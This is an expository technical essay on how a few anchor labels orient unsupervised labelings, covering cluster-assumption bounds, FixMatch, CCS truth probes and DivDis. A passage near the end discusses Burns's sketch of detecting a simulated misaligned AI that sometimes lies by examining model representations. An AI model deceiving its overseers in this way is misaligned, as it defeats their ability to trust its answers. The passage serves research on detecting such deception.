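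Suppose the tree contains a division into $m$ clusters that would mislabel a share $\varepsilon$ of the items if each cluster were given its majority class. For any $\eta \ge \varepsilon$, the method, with the setting that Dasgupta and Hsu use in their experiments, will with high probability mislabel at most $3\varepsilon + \eta$ of the collection. This takes a number of labels proportional to $m/\eta$, times a logarithmic factor, and nobody has to know $m$ or find the good division beforehand. But if $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are both 5 percent, this guarantee still allows 20 percent errors, and the number of labels is some multiple of $20m$, far more than one per cluster.

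They prove this for labels that fall on clusters in proportion to cluster size. Their guarantee for the version that favors mixed clusters is weaker. Either that version samples the parts that need more work at least half as often as random labeling would, or its error is already at most about twice that of the good division, apart from sampling error.

The method does better in practice than its guarantee suggests. On 10,000 MNIST digits, the tree contained a division into 50 clusters with about 12 percent error, and the method found one as good with 400 labels, or eight per cluster. It helped even more with rare classes. In a collection of 43,500 records from seven classes, the rarest class made up 0.014 percent, or about six records. Finding at least one record of every class took more than 8,000 labels with random sampling, compared with 880 for the method of Dasgupta and Hsu.

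### Several signs in a two-class labeling

A true-or-false labeling can also need many anchors, even though there are only two names to give out. Suppose a program sorts statements by checking which of them support or contradict each other. Within geography, it can work out that one pile of statements hangs together and contradicts the other pile. It can do the same within medicine. But if no statement about rivers bears on any statement about drugs, nothing connects the geography piles to the medical ones. Each topic is then a region with its own sign. (Something similar happens in some language models, where a direction that separates true statements from false ones reverses when the statements are negated.)

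With C such regions, there are $2^C$ orientations, so the labeling is missing C bits. An anchor label about a river orients the geography statements but not the medical ones. The last region can't be oriented by elimination, because its sign is independent of the others. Ten pure, equally large regions therefore need ten anchors if one is chosen from each, or 29 on average if they are picked at random.

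If the regions contain errors, the number of anchors needed can grow somewhat faster than C. At a partition accuracy of 0.9, three anchors orient a single region correctly 97 percent of the time, but three anchors in each of ten regions orient all ten correctly only 75 percent of the time. Five per region raise this to 92 percent and seven to 97 percent, so ten regions need 70 anchors to match the reliability of three anchors in one region. Three per region are still enough for someone who only cares about average accuracy, since the expected loss is the same 2.2 percentage points as with a single sign, but not for someone who will rely on each region separately.

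Suppose 1,000 statements cover four topics, and the medical piles have the opposite sign from the rest. Suppose also that nobody notices the regions, and a single vote decides the sign for everything.

| Topic | Statements | Correct if each topic has its own sign | Correct after one global vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 500 | 480 (96%) | 480 (96%) |
| Biology | 300 | 285 (95%) | 285 (95%) |
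| Law | 150 | 141 (94%) | 141 (94%) |
| Medicine | 50 | 48 (96%) | 2 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 954 (95.4%) | 908 (90.8%) |

A vote among five random anchors chooses this orientation, the better of the two global ones, more than 99 percent of the time. The resulting labeling is wrong about nearly every medical statement, but an evaluator who checks 100 random statements will find about 91 labeled correctly and could mistake the errors for ordinary noise. Adding anchors would only make the vote more likely to choose this orientation, which leaves medicine reversed.

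The evaluator could catch the problem by sorting the errors by topic. About five of the nine or so errors in the sample would be medical, and the sample would contain only about five medical statements. The evaluator would need to know which topics might have separate signs and have enough labels to reach the small ones. Drawing at least one statement from a region that holds 5 percent of the collection, with 95 percent probability, takes 59 random labels. Even then, an evaluator who believes there is only one sign will probably attribute a single medical error to noise. A single anchor chosen from medicine, and used only for medicine, would have given the right sign with 96 percent probability.

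The overall accuracy looks good here only because the reversed region is small. If ten equally large regions are all perfectly partitioned, but each region's sign is set by a coin flip, the better global orientation is right for 62 percent of the items on average. An evaluator could easily mistake this for a poor partition and discard it, even though ten well-chosen anchors would make every label correct.

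Some clever ways of choosing anchors make a reversed region harder to find. Dasgupta and Hsu describe data in four groups along a line, holding 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent of the items. The second group has the opposite class from its large neighbor, and the true change of class between the two large groups runs through the third. A common strategy labels a few random items, fits a boundary between the classes, then keeps labeling whichever item lies closest to the boundary. The first few labels will probably all come from the two large groups. That puts the boundary in the third group, so every later label comes from there and none from the second group. The error stays at 5 percent however many labels are added, although a boundary with 2.5 percent error exists.

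## When the groups found are not the classes wanted

A region with the wrong sign is easy to repair once noticed, because flipping it makes nearly all of its labels right. A group that mixes true and false statements is harder to fix, because any single name will be wrong for some of its members. Extra anchor labels don't help if they are used only to name groups.

### The cluster assumption

Methods that label whole groups at once rely on the *cluster assumption* that items grouped together without labels mostly share one class. Seeger stated it informally: two items should have the same label if a path through regions of dense data connects them. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, made the assumption precise enough to prove theorems about it.

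Let $p(x)$ be the density of items at $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that an item at $x$ is true. The clusters $T_1, T_2, \dots$ are the connected pieces of the region where $p(x) \ge t$, for a chosen threshold $t$. We assume that within each cluster, $q(x)$ is either at least one half everywhere or below one half everywhere, so the best guess is the same throughout the cluster. A higher threshold makes this assumption safer but leaves more items outside every cluster.

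Rigollet's procedure has three steps:

1. Use the $u$ unlabeled items to estimate the dense region, preferring an estimate that is slightly too small, and trim off thin stray parts.
2. Divide the estimate into connected pieces, and merge any pieces that lie closer together than $2/\log u$.
3. Give each resulting group the majority class of the labeled items in it.

If the true clusters are well separated and have no thin parts, the excess risk inside them after $n$ labels is at most

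$$\underbrace{\tilde O\!\left(\frac{u^{-\alpha}}{1-\theta}\right)}_{\text{misplaced clusters}} + \underbrace{2\sum_j \delta_j\, e^{-n(\theta\delta_j)^2/2}}_{\text{misnamed clusters}}, \qquad \delta_j = \int_{T_j} |2q(x)-1|\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly the estimate of the dense region improves, $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors, and $\theta$ can be any number between 0 and 1. The factor of 2 comes from Rigollet's proof and is missing from the theorem as printed. If someone knew the clusters exactly, the first term would vanish and $\theta$ would be 1.

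The number $\delta_j$ is small when a cluster is small or its items are split almost evenly between true and false. A cluster that holds a fifth of all items, each true with probability 0.9, has $\delta_j = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The bound greatly overstates how many labels small clusters need. For a pure cluster with 5 percent of the items, the exponential factor falls to 5 percent only after about 2,400 labels, even with $\theta = 1$. But one label from that cluster is enough to name it, and 59 random labels have a 95 percent chance of including one.

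Items outside the clusters don't count towards this bound. The assumption doesn't cover them, so unlabeled data cannot speed up learning there, and Rigollet suggests that with very few labels it may be wiser not to classify them. Choosing the threshold from data requires labels, and Rigollet expects much worse bounds in that case.

### A perfect orientation with 30 percent errors

Rigollet's bound also covers only *excess* risk, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. A cluster in which every item is true with probability 0.7 satisfies the cluster assumption. When the vote labels this cluster "true", its excess risk is zero even though 30 percent of its labels are wrong.

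Suppose a program divides 1,000 statements into two piles of 500. The left pile has 350 true statements and 150 false ones, and the right pile has the reverse. Here is what random anchors achieve if they vote on the orientation:

| Anchors | Chance of a wrong orientation | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 38.6% |
| 13 | 6.2% | 32.5% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 30.7% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 30.0% |

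After about 25 anchors, there is almost nothing left for the vote to fix.

How to fix the remaining 30 percent depends on where the misplaced statements are. If the 150 false statements in the left pile look just like their true neighbors in everything the program measures, no classifier using those measurements could do better, and the remedy is to measure something else. If they instead sit together at one end of the pile, where nearly everything is false, the cluster assumption fails, and a better boundary would remove most of the errors. Both cases give a vote of 70 to 30, but the positions of the labeled items can distinguish them if there are enough labels. The cluster-splitting method of Dasgupta and Hsu uses this information.

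A method that uses labels only to pick the sign can't correct a misplaced boundary, however many labels it gets. Țifrea and colleagues point out that several well-known image methods, including SimCLR and SwAV, work this way. This limitation usually does no harm, because unlabeled images vastly outnumber labeled ones. But for two Gaussian clouds with centers at distance $s$ from the midpoint, training on the labels alone becomes better at roughly $n = s^2u$ labels, where $u$ is the number of unlabeled items. With $s = 0.5$ and 1,000 unlabeled items, that is about 250 labels.

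### When the model is only roughly right

Real groups often match the classes only approximately. Sinha and Belkin found that the first few labels then reduce the excess risk quickly, but only to about $\varepsilon$, the amount by which each class's density differs from the best-fitting member of the assumed family, such as the Gaussians. A boundary based on the best-fitting densities would be slightly misplaced even if those densities were known exactly.

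Naming the regions still takes few labels. Sinha and Belkin's formula gives 24 labels for a 95 percent chance of naming them correctly if the best classifier is wrong 10 percent of the time, the classes are equally common and the mismatch is negligible. A larger mismatch increases this number by an amount that depends on constants they leave unspecified.

Additional unlabeled items also stop helping beyond about $u^* = d^3/\varepsilon^3$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, because the model's own error is then larger than the uncertainty left in the fit. The value of a label therefore differs across four situations, which the following table lists without constants and logarithmic factors.

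| Unlabeled items | Labels | Excess risk shrinks like | What more data would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $u^*$ | Few | $e^{-n} + d/u^{1/3}$ | Labels name the regions, and unlabeled items place them |
| Above $u^*$ | Few | $e^{-n}$ | Labels name the regions, and unlabeled items do nothing |
| Below $u^*$ | More than naming takes | Roughly the mean of $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $d/u^{1/3}$ | Both help to place the boundary |
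| Any number | Enough to exhaust the model | $1/\sqrt n$ at best | Labels find the true boundary without the model, and unlabeled items do nothing |

The third rate is more of a heuristic than a theorem, since Sinha and Belkin average the rates for the two kinds of data to get it. The last row matters most to anyone hoping to use only a handful of labels. At that stage, reducing the excess risk from four percentage points to one takes about 16 times as many labels and requires dropping the model that made the first few labels so effective.

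### Whether unlabeled data can find the groups

All of this assumes that there are enough unlabeled items to reveal the groups. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, work out when there are enough for groups with sharp edges in a $d$-dimensional unit cube. Their method puts two items in the same group if a chain of unlabeled items connects them in short steps with no sudden jump in density. This works only if the gap between groups is wider than the typical distance between neighboring unlabeled items, which is about $u^{-1/d}$ for $u$ unlabeled items.

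Labeled items are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. In a square, 100 labeled items have a spacing of about 0.1 and 10,000 unlabeled items a spacing of about 0.01. If the gap between groups is 0.2, the labels can find the groups by themselves and unlabeled data bring no improvement in the rate. If it is 0.005, neither kind of data can find them. Unlabeled data help in between, for instance at 0.05. In ten dimensions, the same numbers of items have spacings of 0.63 and 0.40, and getting the spacing down to 0.2 takes about ten million items. (These figures ignore constants and logarithms.)

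When the gap is in the helpful range, the benefit can be very large. Suppose two separate groups have opposite majority classes. For someone who knows the groups, the excess risk falls exponentially with the number of labels $n$. Without that knowledge, the worst-case excess risk in $d$ dimensions falls only as $n^{-1/d}$, so in ten dimensions halving it takes about a thousand times as many labels. However, the guarantee for achieving the exponential rate from unlabeled data requires the number of unlabeled items to grow exponentially with $n$.

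Singh and colleagues use this to explain why earlier theorists disagreed about unlabeled data. For any fixed gap between groups, a growing supply of labels will eventually reveal the groups, so theorems about the long run show no improvement in the rate from unlabeled data. Those theorems don't describe what happens with only ten labels. Where groups overlap, the density jumps, and enough unlabeled items can locate that jump more precisely than the labels can, so the advantage can last however many labels arrive. Both arguments require sharp edges, which clusters that fade out gradually, such as Gaussians, don't have.

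### Why clusters alone prove nothing about classes

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, are much more pessimistic. They ask how many labels a learner saves by knowing the distribution of the unlabeled items perfectly, without any assumption about how classes relate to that distribution.

Suppose that items lie on a line, and that everything to the left of some unknown point is true and everything to the right is false. Without any unlabeled data, 300 labels are enough to get the error below 1 percent with 95 percent probability. Someone who knows the distribution needs only 185 labels if they place the dividing point halfway, by share of items, between the last true label and the first false one. The ratio between the two label counts approaches two as the required confidence rises, and Ben-David and colleagues prove that no other use of the distribution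 would save appreciably more.

The proof works by stretching the dense parts of the line and squeezing the sparse parts until the items are evenly spread. This removes the clusters, but the task is still to find one dividing point, and it is exactly as hard as before. Clusters therefore help only someone who already has reason to believe that the class changes between them. Ben-David and colleagues conjecture that the saving stays within a constant factor for other kinds of classifier too. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* disputes the general belief that the saving is marginal without such assumptions, and presents a contrary result.

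A method that looks for gaps between classes can fail even when the classes are clean. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, the bell-curve example from the two-class theory, the classes are two Gaussians with variance 1 and centers two units apart. Their sum has a single peak, exactly where the best boundary should go. Castelli and Cover's likelihood test still works here because the shapes of the two parts are given in advance. A method that looks for separate dense regions finds only one, so it gives every item the same label and gets half of them wrong.

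In another example, one Gaussian is twice as wide as the other, and the combined density does have a dip. A boundary at the bottom of the dip produces about a quarter more errors than the best boundary. (The paper gives error rates of 0.21 and 0.17, but these seem to be sums over the two classes, so the averages would be half as large.) With a more contrived pair of densities, a boundary at the dip produces twice as many errors as the best one.

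They also argue that Rigollet's version of the cluster assumption reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of about $d$ in the worst case. This is compatible with his exponential rate, because the worst case includes clusters split almost evenly between the classes, where a vote needs very many labels. The argument is weaker than it looks, because it compares Rigollet's clusters with cells that have flat walls, and a flat wall can't separate some valid clusters, such as two interlocking crescents.

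### Orienting and checking

The unlabeled data can't reveal whether the groups match the classes, so anyone who wants to know has to use labels. Estimating a partition accuracy $a$ to within a margin $w$, at 95 percent confidence, takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, a(1-a)}{w^2}$$

random labels. For an accuracy near 0.9 and a margin of five percentage points, that is about 140, whereas three anchors orient such a partition correctly 97 percent of the time. At an accuracy of 0.712, about 13 anchors settle the orientation with 95 percent reliability, and measuring the accuracy to within five points takes about 315.

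It is tempting to let the anchors do both jobs. If somebody looks up three statements and the labeling gets all three right, that feels like confirmation. But the anchors have already chosen the orientation that suits them. A single anchor will *always* agree with a labeling that it has just oriented, even if the partition is worthless. With more anchors, the chance that all of them agree is $a^n + (1-a)^n$:

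| Anchors | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.7 | Accuracy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 37% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 6% |
| 13 | 25% | 1% | 0.02% |

Three anchors are unanimous for a quarter of partitions that are no better than chance, and unanimity is only twice as likely at an accuracy of 0.9 as at 0.7. On average, a partition no better than chance scores 75 percent on the three anchors used to orient it. Thirteen unanimous anchors are good evidence that a partition is better than chance, but a partition with an accuracy of 0.8 would still produce them about one time in twenty.

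The solution is to check the labeling on random items that were not used to orient it. A rough check that distinguishes an accuracy of 0.9 from one of 0.7, with about a 5 percent chance of error either way, takes only about 40 labels.

### Photographs with one label per class

In image classification, for example, *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) trains a network on a few labeled photographs and many unlabeled ones. For each unlabeled photograph, the network first classifies a slightly altered copy, perhaps flipped or shifted. If it gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, FixMatch treats that class as the photograph's label and trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy.

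With four labels for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, the better of two versions of FixMatch averaged 88.6 percent accuracy. The same kind of network trained on the 40 labeled photographs alone reached about 35 percent, so most of the accuracy came from the unlabeled data. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, four labels per class gave only about 50 percent. Adding information about class sizes, by pushing the network to predict each class as often as it occurs among the labels, raised this to 60 percent.

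Sohn and colleagues tried one label per class. They drew four random sets of ten labeled photographs and trained on each set four times. Accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 85.3 percent, with a median of 64.3. The choice of photographs seems to have affected accuracy more than luck in training did, since all four runs on one set scored between 61 and 67 percent, and all four on another between 68 and 75. But luck in training also matters. In a separate test, five runs with the same 40 labels had error rates from 5.5 to 13.3 percent.

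To find out what makes a good labeled set, they sorted the training photographs from most to least typical of their class, cut the list into eight parts, and built each set by drawing one photograph per class from a single part. The most typical photographs gave a median accuracy of 78 percent, and those from the middle of the list gave 65 percent. With the least typical ones, training failed completely and accuracy was 10 percent, the same as guessing. The sorting relied on networks trained with all the labels, so the experiment tested an explanation and is not a practical method.

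A good set of labels can't make up for a poor way of forming groups. On STL-10, another collection with ten classes, *Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports 35.8 percent accuracy for FixMatch and 64.2 percent for its own method, both with four labels per class. Among other changes, its method selects which of the network's predictions to train on partly by using earlier predictions for the same photograph, and it constrains the share of selected predictions that goes to each class. Since both methods used the same number of labels, the 28-point difference came from better use of the unlabeled photographs.

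These accuracies are out of date. FixMatch's network for CIFAR-10 had only 1.5 million parameters, and by 2022 Hacohen and colleagues had passed 93 percent with ten well-chosen labels. A model that has first learned good features from other images should be less sensitive to a poor label, because it relies less on labels to form the groups.

In the two-class theory, one random label lowers the expected error in the bell-curve example to 26.7 percent. This figure is an average over all the items that could have been drawn, and the expected error for a particular item can be quite different. It is 17 percent if the labeled item has a score of 2, and 43 percent if it has a score of 0.2, near the boundary. The error in any actual run is either 15.9 percent, if the orientation is right, or 84.1 percent, if it is wrong.

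The theory also assumes that the groups are fixed before any labels are used, so an unusual example can at worst give a group the wrong name. In FixMatch, the labels help form the groups. If the only labeled frog is atypical, the network may learn the wrong features for frogs, mislabel other photographs and then train on those mistakes. That would explain why unusual examples can ruin the whole classifier.

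Typical examples are therefore the best anchors, but they are the worst items for checking the labeling because it rarely gets them wrong. In the bell-curve example, the correctly oriented labeling gets 84 percent of all items right, but 99 percent of those with scores above 2 or below −2. Someone who picked clear-cut cases would almost always orient the labeling correctly, and could then check dozens more without finding a mistake.

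## Choosing among several coherent labelings

A partition can be clean, consistent and correctly oriented on every clear-cut example, and still track something other than truth. Suppose people are mistaken about 20 of the 1,000 statements. A program that searches for confident and logically consistent answers might find the labeling that matches the facts, the *human-belief labeling*, which marks as true whatever people would say is true, or a labeling based on some unrelated feature of the text. If all of these satisfy the program's objective about equally well, they are *candidate labelings*, and we must use the anchor labels to select both a labeling and its sign.

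The *disagreement set* of two candidate labelings is the set of items on which they differ. A labeling and its reverse differ on every item, so a correct label on any item distinguishes them. The factual and human-belief labelings differ on only 20 of the 1,000 statements, so a correct label on any of the other 980 fits both.

### Arbitrary features and the CCS loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any way of answering the questions, however arbitrary, can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. If a rule $h$ assigns each question a 0 or a 1, a probe can output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. These outputs add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The loss by itself therefore provides none of the 999 bits needed to split 1,000 questions correctly into two groups.

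The theorem shows only that such probes exist. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which can't produce every labeling unless there are few questions relative to the number of dimensions in each activation. Training may also favor some labelings over others. Farquhar and colleagues suspected that it favors whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, so they added prominent features to test this.

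In the first experiment, they took film reviews and added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The probes were supposed to separate positive reviews from negative ones using the activations of the language model Chinchilla-70B. They did this well on the original prompts, but with the extra words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, sorted the prompts by the extra word with 100 percent accuracy.

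CCS can find the extra word even though both halves of a contrast pair contain the same one. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose one activation is +1 when a prompt contains "positive" and "Banana", or "negative" and "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Its average over all the "positive" halves is zero, so subtracting that average removes nothing. In a Banana pair, the "positive" half has +1 and the "negative" half has −1, and in a Shed pair the signs are reversed. A probe that reads this activation gives confident and opposite scores to the two halves of every pair, but its answers depend only on the extra word.

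Laurito and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no labels. It clusters the pairs by the average activation of their two halves, which should not depend on which half is true, and then subtracts averages within each cluster separately. In a cluster of Banana pairs, every "positive" half has the same +1, so the subtraction removes it. On the language model Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS in the random-word test from 0.53 to about 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labels. But they acknowledge that the remedy doesn't separate what a model knows from its simulation of what somebody else knows.

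Two more experiments by Farquhar and colleagues address that harder problem. In one, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods found Alice's opinion but did poorly at classifying the review itself. An instruction-tuned version of another model gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have tracked an opinion at all, because checking whether the answer repeated the same word ("positive" or "negative") would produce the same result.

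In the other experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion about the item. It showed her naming the topics of several texts, always correctly unless the text was about a company, in which case she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on those texts, although CCS did relatively well on the other texts. The experimenters had fixed each probe's sign using only texts on other topics, where Alice's answers match the truth, so the probes that followed Alice and the probes that followed the truth were both oriented correctly. No number of labels from those other topics could have distinguished the two kinds of probe, but one label on a company text probably could have.

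This last result is less solid than the first two. Other unsupervised methods gave mostly correct answers on the same prompts, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three other models.

### Burns's argument that few bits remain

Burns, who led the work on CCS, had already considered rival labelings in 2022 and thought that they would be few enough to handle. He had in mind a future language model that knows things people don't. His argument has four steps:

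1. The model consistently represents only a few *truth-like* features, meaning features that obey the same logical rules as truth. Whether a statement is true, and whether a person would believe it, are both useful for predicting text. Whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it usually isn't.
2. Researchers can list these features. They could find one with something like CCS, search for another that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until they run out.
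3. One feature on the list is whether the statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell.
4. Researchers can supply the remaining bits without labels.

Burns expected one to three bits, or two to eight candidates, to remain after the third step. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would make little difference.

Burns supports the third step with a thought experiment. A model reads a series of questions that are too hard for people, each followed by its correct answer. If the model knows the answer to the next question, predicting the text well means continuing the pattern, so the model needs to represent which answer is true. Burns put the probability that future models would represent truth this way at about 75 to 80 percent, though much of his confidence came from the possibility of modifying a model that didn't do so by default.

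Huben, in a reply that Farquhar and colleagues cite, doubts the first step. Language models are good at playing roles, so they might contain hundreds of truth-like features, such as what a superhumanly intelligent anarchist or liberal would believe. These features would conflict in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues similarly object that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

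There is little evidence on how many such features a model has. The experiments with Alice show that a model can represent an extra one when the prompt introduces a character, but Burns had allowed for that. His claim was about features that the model represents consistently, without being prompted to.

The disagreement about the number of candidates also matters less than it seems. Picking one candidate out of 300 takes 8.2 bits, which is within the ten bits Burns was willing to accept. Having many candidates is a problem mainly because some of them are then likely to be nearly identical to the true labeling.

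### From bits to labels

Suppose the list contains $M$ candidates. One is right about everything, and each of the others differs from it on a share $d$ of the items. A wrong candidate agrees with one random correct label with probability $1 - d$, and with $n$ of them with probability $(1-d)^n$. The chance that any wrong candidate survives is therefore at most $(M-1)(1-d)^n$. To get this below 5 percent, we need

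$$n \ge \frac{\ln\left(20(M-1)\right)}{-\ln(1-d)}$$

random labels. The following table compares this with the number of labels needed when someone can always find an item on which the surviving candidates split evenly.

| Candidates | Bits | Random labels if they differ on 50% of items | On 10% | On 1% | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 29 | 299 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 47 | 492 | 3 |
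| 300 | 8.2 | 13 | 83 | 866 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 15 | 95 | 988 | 10 |

Burns was right that resolving ten bits isn't much harder than resolving one. Going from two candidate labelings to 1,024 only about triples the number of random labels needed. That number grows tenfold if the candidates differ on 1 percent of items instead of 10 percent. Deciding at the same time whether to reverse the labeling adds one bit but requires almost no extra labels, because the reverse of a nearly correct labeling is wrong on nearly every item.

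When two candidate labelings differ on 1 percent of items, nearly all of the 299 random labels fall on items where the candidates agree and don't help choose between them. Comparing the two labelings first and looking up the true label of just one item where they differ gives the same result.

Failing to separate two such candidates lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but that 1 percent could consist of the questions that people get wrong. Those questions are the main reason to want an unsupervised method.

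With longer lists of candidates, how much it helps to choose which items to label depends on how the candidates' disagreements overlap. Suppose that 1,024 candidates agree on 80 percent of the items and split evenly on each of the rest, and that any two differ on about 10 percent of all items. Skipping the items they all agree on and drawing at random from the rest reduces the number of labels needed from 95 to 15. Choosing each item so that its label rules out half of the remaining candidates reduces the number to ten.

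Suppose there are only 20 candidates, and each departs from the majority answer on its own separate 5 percent of the items. Any two still differ on 10 percent. But on every item, one candidate disagrees with the other 19, so no item splits the list evenly. Even when we choose which items to label, finding the right candidate takes ten or eleven labels on average and as many as 19, although identifying one of 20 candidates requires only 4.3 bits of information.

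Learning theorists measure this with the *disagreement coefficient*. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines it, roughly, by taking all the hypotheses that are wrong on at most a share $r$ of the items, finding the share of items on which at least two of them disagree, and dividing that share by $r$. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over the relevant range of $r$. With $r$ at 10 percent, the ratio is 2 in the example with 1,024 candidates and 10 in the example with 20. The number of labels needed depends on the coefficient for methods such as CAL, which requests a label only where the surviving hypotheses disagree.

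*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives similar advice for systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. In these systems, several interpretations of the input may satisfy the same rules. The average number of random labels needed to rule out the wrong interpretations seems to grow in proportion to $|N|/|\Delta|$, the number of items divided by the number in dispute. The paper recommends repeatedly labeling the item that could eliminate the most rival interpretations. It gives no worst-case guarantee for this strategy. The example with 20 candidates shows that a single label can sometimes eliminate very few of them.

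These calculations assume that one candidate makes no mistakes, but all real candidates make some. Choosing between two imperfect candidates is another orientation problem, because on yes-or-no questions their labels are opposites throughout the disagreement set. If the better candidate is right about 75 percent of that set, nine labels drawn from it pick the better candidate about 95 percent of the time, just as in a vote on a partition with accuracy 0.75. If the disagreement set makes up a fifth of all items, the same reliability takes about 50 labels drawn from the whole collection.

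### When nobody can label the disagreement set

Knowing which item to label doesn't help if nobody knows the correct label. On the 20 statements that people get wrong, an anchor label that records what people believe supports the human-belief labeling, and collecting more such labels would increase confidence in the wrong choice.

A useful label has to come from a source other than current opinion, such as an experiment, a computer-checkable proof or, for a forecast, the eventual outcome. One such label may be enough, but if no item in the disagreement set can be labeled this way, no number of anchor labels will be sufficient.

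Burns proposed a way to choose between the last two features without labels. Suppose one represents what a human would say and the other represents what the model believes. On questions that only the model can answer, the first should give probabilities close to 50/50, because people don't know the answer, while the second should give a confident "true" or "false". The researchers only need to know which questions are too hard for people, not the answers to them.

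The proposal seems sound for questions where people know they don't know the answer. It fails for common misconceptions, where people are confident but wrong, because the human-belief labeling would be confident too. Confidence also doesn't single out the truth on hard questions if the list includes the beliefs of a simulated character who has an answer to everything.

Burns considered one such character, a misaligned AI system that sometimes lies. If the two remaining features are what the model believes and what it thinks this system would say, the lies are the items on which they differ. Burns suggested that the simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying. The lies should then be easier to predict from the representations behind the liar's answers than from those behind the honest answers, and researchers could measure this difference. He presented this only as a rough sketch.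 It depends on the lying being deliberate, so it wouldn't expose a character who is sincerely mistaken.

### Listing the candidates before choosing

Several image classifiers can also fit the same data equally well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a collection in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could fit the labels by recognizing either the animal or the background. A single labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which of the two the labels refer to.

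Their method, DivDis, starts with labeled *source* data, where the ambiguity exists, and unlabeled *target* data, where the rival features come apart. This makes it less than fully unsupervised, but the source labels can't choose between the rivals. It trains one network with several *heads*, each of which is a separate classifier on top of shared layers, to minimize

$$\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

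The first term makes every head $f_i$ fit the source labels. The second is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the target data, which measures how much can be inferred about one prediction from the other and is zero when they are independent. The third discourages heads from giving nearly every target item the same class. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the terms' relative weights.

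Rewarding independent predictions is better than rewarding disagreement, because two heads with independent predictions are more likely to rely on different features. A head and its exact reverse disagree on every item but rely on the same feature, so a list containing both would offer only a choice of sign.

Next, the method finds the target items on which the heads' predictions differ most, obtains their labels, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. They tested the method on versions of standard datasets in which an irrelevant feature predicts the source labels perfectly. In one of these, Waterbirds, all the waterbirds in the source photographs appear over water and all the landbirds over land. The following table gives accuracy on the group in the target data that was classified least accurately, such as waterbirds photographed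 over land.

| Collection | Guessing | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA (mouth open or closed) | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | 33.3% | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The 7 percent for ordinary training shows that the network had learned to recognize the background. Group DRO is a method for protecting small groups, but it needs examples of them in the training data, which had none. Since only DivDis used target data, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. In a fairer test, two rival methods also received labels from the target data, and DivDis with 4 labels still outperformed both of them with 128.

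The labels would have been almost useless without a good list of classifiers to choose from. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to two independently trained classifiers, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was 36 percent, presumably because both had learned to classify images by their background.

Another experiment compared chosen labels with random ones. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and in the source data the digit always predicted the vehicle. One label was enough to pick the better head when the method chose the item, while random labeling worked with 32 labels. This roughly matches the calculations above. If the vehicle head is right on about 75 percent of the target images and the digit head on about half, a reliable choice takes around 20 random labels. A single label from the disagreement set would identify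 the better head only 75 percent of the time, but DivDis picks an item on which the heads disagree most strongly, and confident predictions tend to be more reliable.

Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for $N$ imperfect heads. To find the best one with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this gives about 880 labels. In the earlier example with a disagreement set of one fifth, the two candidates also differ in accuracy by ten percentage points, and about 50 random labels are enough. The bound is so much higher because its proof estimates each head's error separately and ignores the fact that the heads agree on most items. Like the table of candidates, it grows slowly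 with the length of the list and quickly as the best candidates become harder to tell apart.

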